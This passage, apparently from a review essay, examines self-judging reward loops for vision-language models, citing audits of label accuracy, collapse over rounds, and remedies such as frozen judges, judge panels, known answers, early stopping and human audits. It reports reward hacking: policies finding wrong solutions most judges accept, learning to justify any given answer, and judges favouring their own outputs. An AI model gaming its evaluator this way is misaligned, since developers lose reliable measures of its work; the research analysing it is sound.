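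The index was 1.464 when GPT-4o judged the answers, 0.716 in simulations where a coin flip decided, and 0.461 when DeepSeek-chat judged its own answers. By this measure, self-judging produced less concentration than chance, whereas the amplification argument predicts more.

There is a more basic problem with the numbers. Each of the 11 strategies starts with 9.1% of the weight. If one of them won all 16 rounds, the stated rule would give it a final weight of only

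$$\frac{1.08^{16}}{1.08^{16} + 10} \approx 25.5\%$$

The index would then be about 0.57, so neither the paper's 48.4% nor an average of 0.716 for coin flips is possible under the paper's own rule. Either the experiment used a different rule or the figures are wrong.

Liu's later experiments include repeated runs, ten of them with real images, to test whether the weights an agent learns on one kind of task carry over to the other. When DeepSeek-chat judged itself, 29 of 30 runs showed a carry-over of exactly zero. Liu interprets this as near-complete immunity, but it means that two separately trained sets of weights were identical. Since the agent draws its strategies at random, this would be very unlikely unless the weights had never changed, for example because the program couldn't read the verdicts.

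The paper is weak evidence about judges and no evidence about what happens to a model's abilities when it trains on its own judgements.

### What the outside checks catch

Many published self-reward loops use an outside signal to correct the policy. CSR uses CLIP, an image-similarity model, and Vision-SR1 uses an answer key. But an outside check only helps against errors it can detect. CLIP probably misses a wrong count of cars, and an answer key can't catch false details that don't affect the answer. Majority voting adds no outside information about which answer is correct.

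Developers could measure how often their loop rewards the wrong answer, but they rarely do. Jiang's survey lists more than 40 self-improving methods for multimodal reasoning. It marks only four as including an audit of the evaluator's accuracy, and only two of those audits covered several rounds. Some of the other methods need an audit less because they use answer keys or computed answers, but many rely on votes or on the model's own grades.

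The few audits that Jiang cites found many errors. In one, people checked labels for 500 questions that a model had written about images. Majority voting gave the wrong answer for 24% of the questions it retained, and a model acting as judge for 18%. When a program computed the answers from structured records, only 5.6% were wrong.

The two audits that covered several rounds both found that the majority answers used as labels became less accurate. In VisPlay, where one copy of a model writes questions about images and another answers them, accuracy fell from 72% to 61% in three rounds. In Video-Zero, a similar loop for videos, it fell from 64.5% to 37.5% in five. By the end, Video-Zero's training rewarded wrong answers to most questions.

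These declines may reflect harder questions rather than worse judging, because both loops train the question writer to produce harder questions. VisPlay attributes its own decline to this. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having the final model relabel the first-round questions. If its accuracy on those had also fallen, harder questions couldn't be the cause.

### Gains in short loops

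Many loops did improve their models by measures that don't depend on the judge's opinion. For example, MM-UPT improved on mathematics benchmarks that have correct answers, so a model can't raise its score just by producing answers a judge prefers. The amplification argument's prediction about the first few rounds must therefore be wrong.

It may still be right about longer training. According to Jiang, loops that update a model's weights have used either one continuous training run or two to nine separate rounds. Only two of the loops with separate rounds went beyond five. ISR-DPO, which trains a model to answer questions about videos, was still improving in its ninth round. Marvo, which trains a model to use visual tools, began to get worse after the fifth or sixth of its eight rounds.

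Rentschler and Roberts's model would also have looked like a complete success if they had stopped training at 90% accuracy. Jiang cites another text-only study, in which long training on majority votes ended in reward hacking and an abrupt collapse. Nobody appears to have trained on majority votes for image tasks for that long.

A rising average score can also hide losses on individual tests. Over three rounds of VisPlay, the average rose while the score on MM-Vet, a test that combines several visual skills, fell from 48.62 to 38.07. Jiang found no reasoning method that measured whether a model could still do what it had learned in earlier rounds.

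Teams usually measured the gains from their own methods and chose the benchmarks, the number of rounds and sometimes the stopping point, as Lin and colleagues did for their judge. Independent tests with these choices fixed in advance would provide stronger evidence.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the model's judgements. Most of the loops that update weights start from Qwen2.5-VL or Qwen3-VL, and in other research, text-only Qwen models improved even with rewards unrelated to correctness. Training may bring out an ability the model already had, such as reasoning in a useful format, without teaching it anything about images. A fair test would compare the loop with ordinary training using the same amount of computation, but Jiang notes that such controls are rare.

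Small changes to the reward can determine whether a loop helps. In TTRV, also covered by the survey, rewarding only the majority answer lowered accuracy on four of five visual question benchmarks. Rewarding each answer in proportion to its frequency, with a term that controls how varied the answers are, raised accuracy on all five.

### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves | Cost |
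|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy as judge | Changes in the judge as the policy trains | The judge's original errors and preferences | Memory for a second copy |
| Separate judge | Preference for the policy's own style, if the models are unrelated | The other judge's weaknesses | Running another model |
| Panel of judges | Reliance on one judge's quirks | Weaknesses that the judges share | Running several models |
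| Some known answers | Rewards for tricks that lead to wrong answers | Errors that don't affect the answer | Labelled questions |
| Early stopping | The decline after the best point | The weakness that caused it | A trustworthy test outside the loop |
| Human audit | Errors going unnoticed | The errors, until developers act on the results | People's time throughout training |

Freezing the judge makes sense if training would weaken the model's ability to judge, as training on answers did for several models built on Qwen2.5-VL. But a frozen judge keeps its initial errors, and a policy can still learn to exploit them. Rentschler and Roberts found little difference between using a frozen copy of Qwen3 as the judge and using one that changed with the policy. In an image-generation experiment that Jiang cites, a model improved by 0.5 points when trained on the frozen starting model's choices between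 two images. It improved by 8.6 points when trained on charts that a program had checked, with the same requests and number of training steps. Both signals stayed fixed, so this comparison is better evidence about signal quality than about freezing.

A separate judge helps against self-preference only if it is not too closely related to the policy. Because models can favor outputs from their own family, a developer training a Qwen-based policy should avoid a Qwen-based judge where possible. Xiong and colleagues used LLaVA-Critic to train a policy built from the same base model. A model's lineage can be hard to establish because it may have learned from the outputs of another company's model.

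Averaging several judges reduces measured bias. Koyama and colleagues combined GPT-4o, InternVL2.5, Eagle2, LLaVA-OneVision and DeepSeek-VL2, using more than 26,000 human-rated captions to set the weights. Without references, the combination's values for the twelve writers ranged from −0.90 to 0.67, while the single judges' self-preference values ranged from 0.86 to 3.03. Part of this difference comes from measuring bias as distance from the judges' average, because a mixture of five judges tends to lie near that average. The combination agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did on one set of captions (a Kendall's tau of 0.564 against 0.561) and less well on another (0.590 against 0.615).

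A judging method that shows less bias in a test can still fail in training. Rentschler and Roberts also tried a panel made up of the policy and three frozen models from other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the policy found wrong solutions that most of the judges accepted. If all the judges tend to agree with confident statements, averaging their scores can't remove that tendency.

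Known answers were the only remedy in that study that prevented the collapse instead of postponing it, and they were needed for only 1% to 10% of the problems. This is harder to do for questions with no single answer. For descriptions, developers could give the judge a few verified facts about some of the images, such as the four cars and the fence. This would catch a wrong count but not an invented lighthouse, unless the facts also listed what isn't in the photo. Nobody has shown that 1% is enough for descriptions, which can be wrong in many more ways than a numerical answer can.

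Training with an answer key can also teach a policy to justify whatever answer it is given. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts showed the policy the correct answer with each problem during training and replaced it with a random one in the test. The policy trained with the answer key mostly argued for the random answer. A policy whose judge considered whether the solution followed logically from the question still solved over 80% of the problems. Known answers and judgements of the reasoning therefore correct different faults, and a loop can use both.

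Early stopping takes little effort once a developer has a test that shows when to stop. The test needs held-out questions with reliable answers, because the reward keeps rising during a collapse. Those questions become a less independent measure each time they influence a decision. A stricter version of early stopping is to undo any round that doesn't improve the held-out score. Jiang reports that several methods that leave the model's weights unchanged already do this when they add new skills or notes. Loops that update weights generally accept every change.

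A human audit is the most general remedy, because people can notice problems that nobody planned for, such as Vero's self-praise. It needn't be large. Checking 200 labels per round would be enough to detect a fall in label accuracy from 72% to 61%, as in VisPlay. The standard error of the difference would be about 4.7 points, so the 11-point fall would be 2.3 standard errors. Checking 50 labels per round would not be enough, because the standard error would be over nine points.

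Which items auditors check matters as much as how many. A fixed set of questions shows whether the judge is changing, but it won't contain tricks the policy has learned since the set was made. So auditors also need to check some of the policy's newest responses, especially those with the highest rewards, where successful tricks are most likely to appear.
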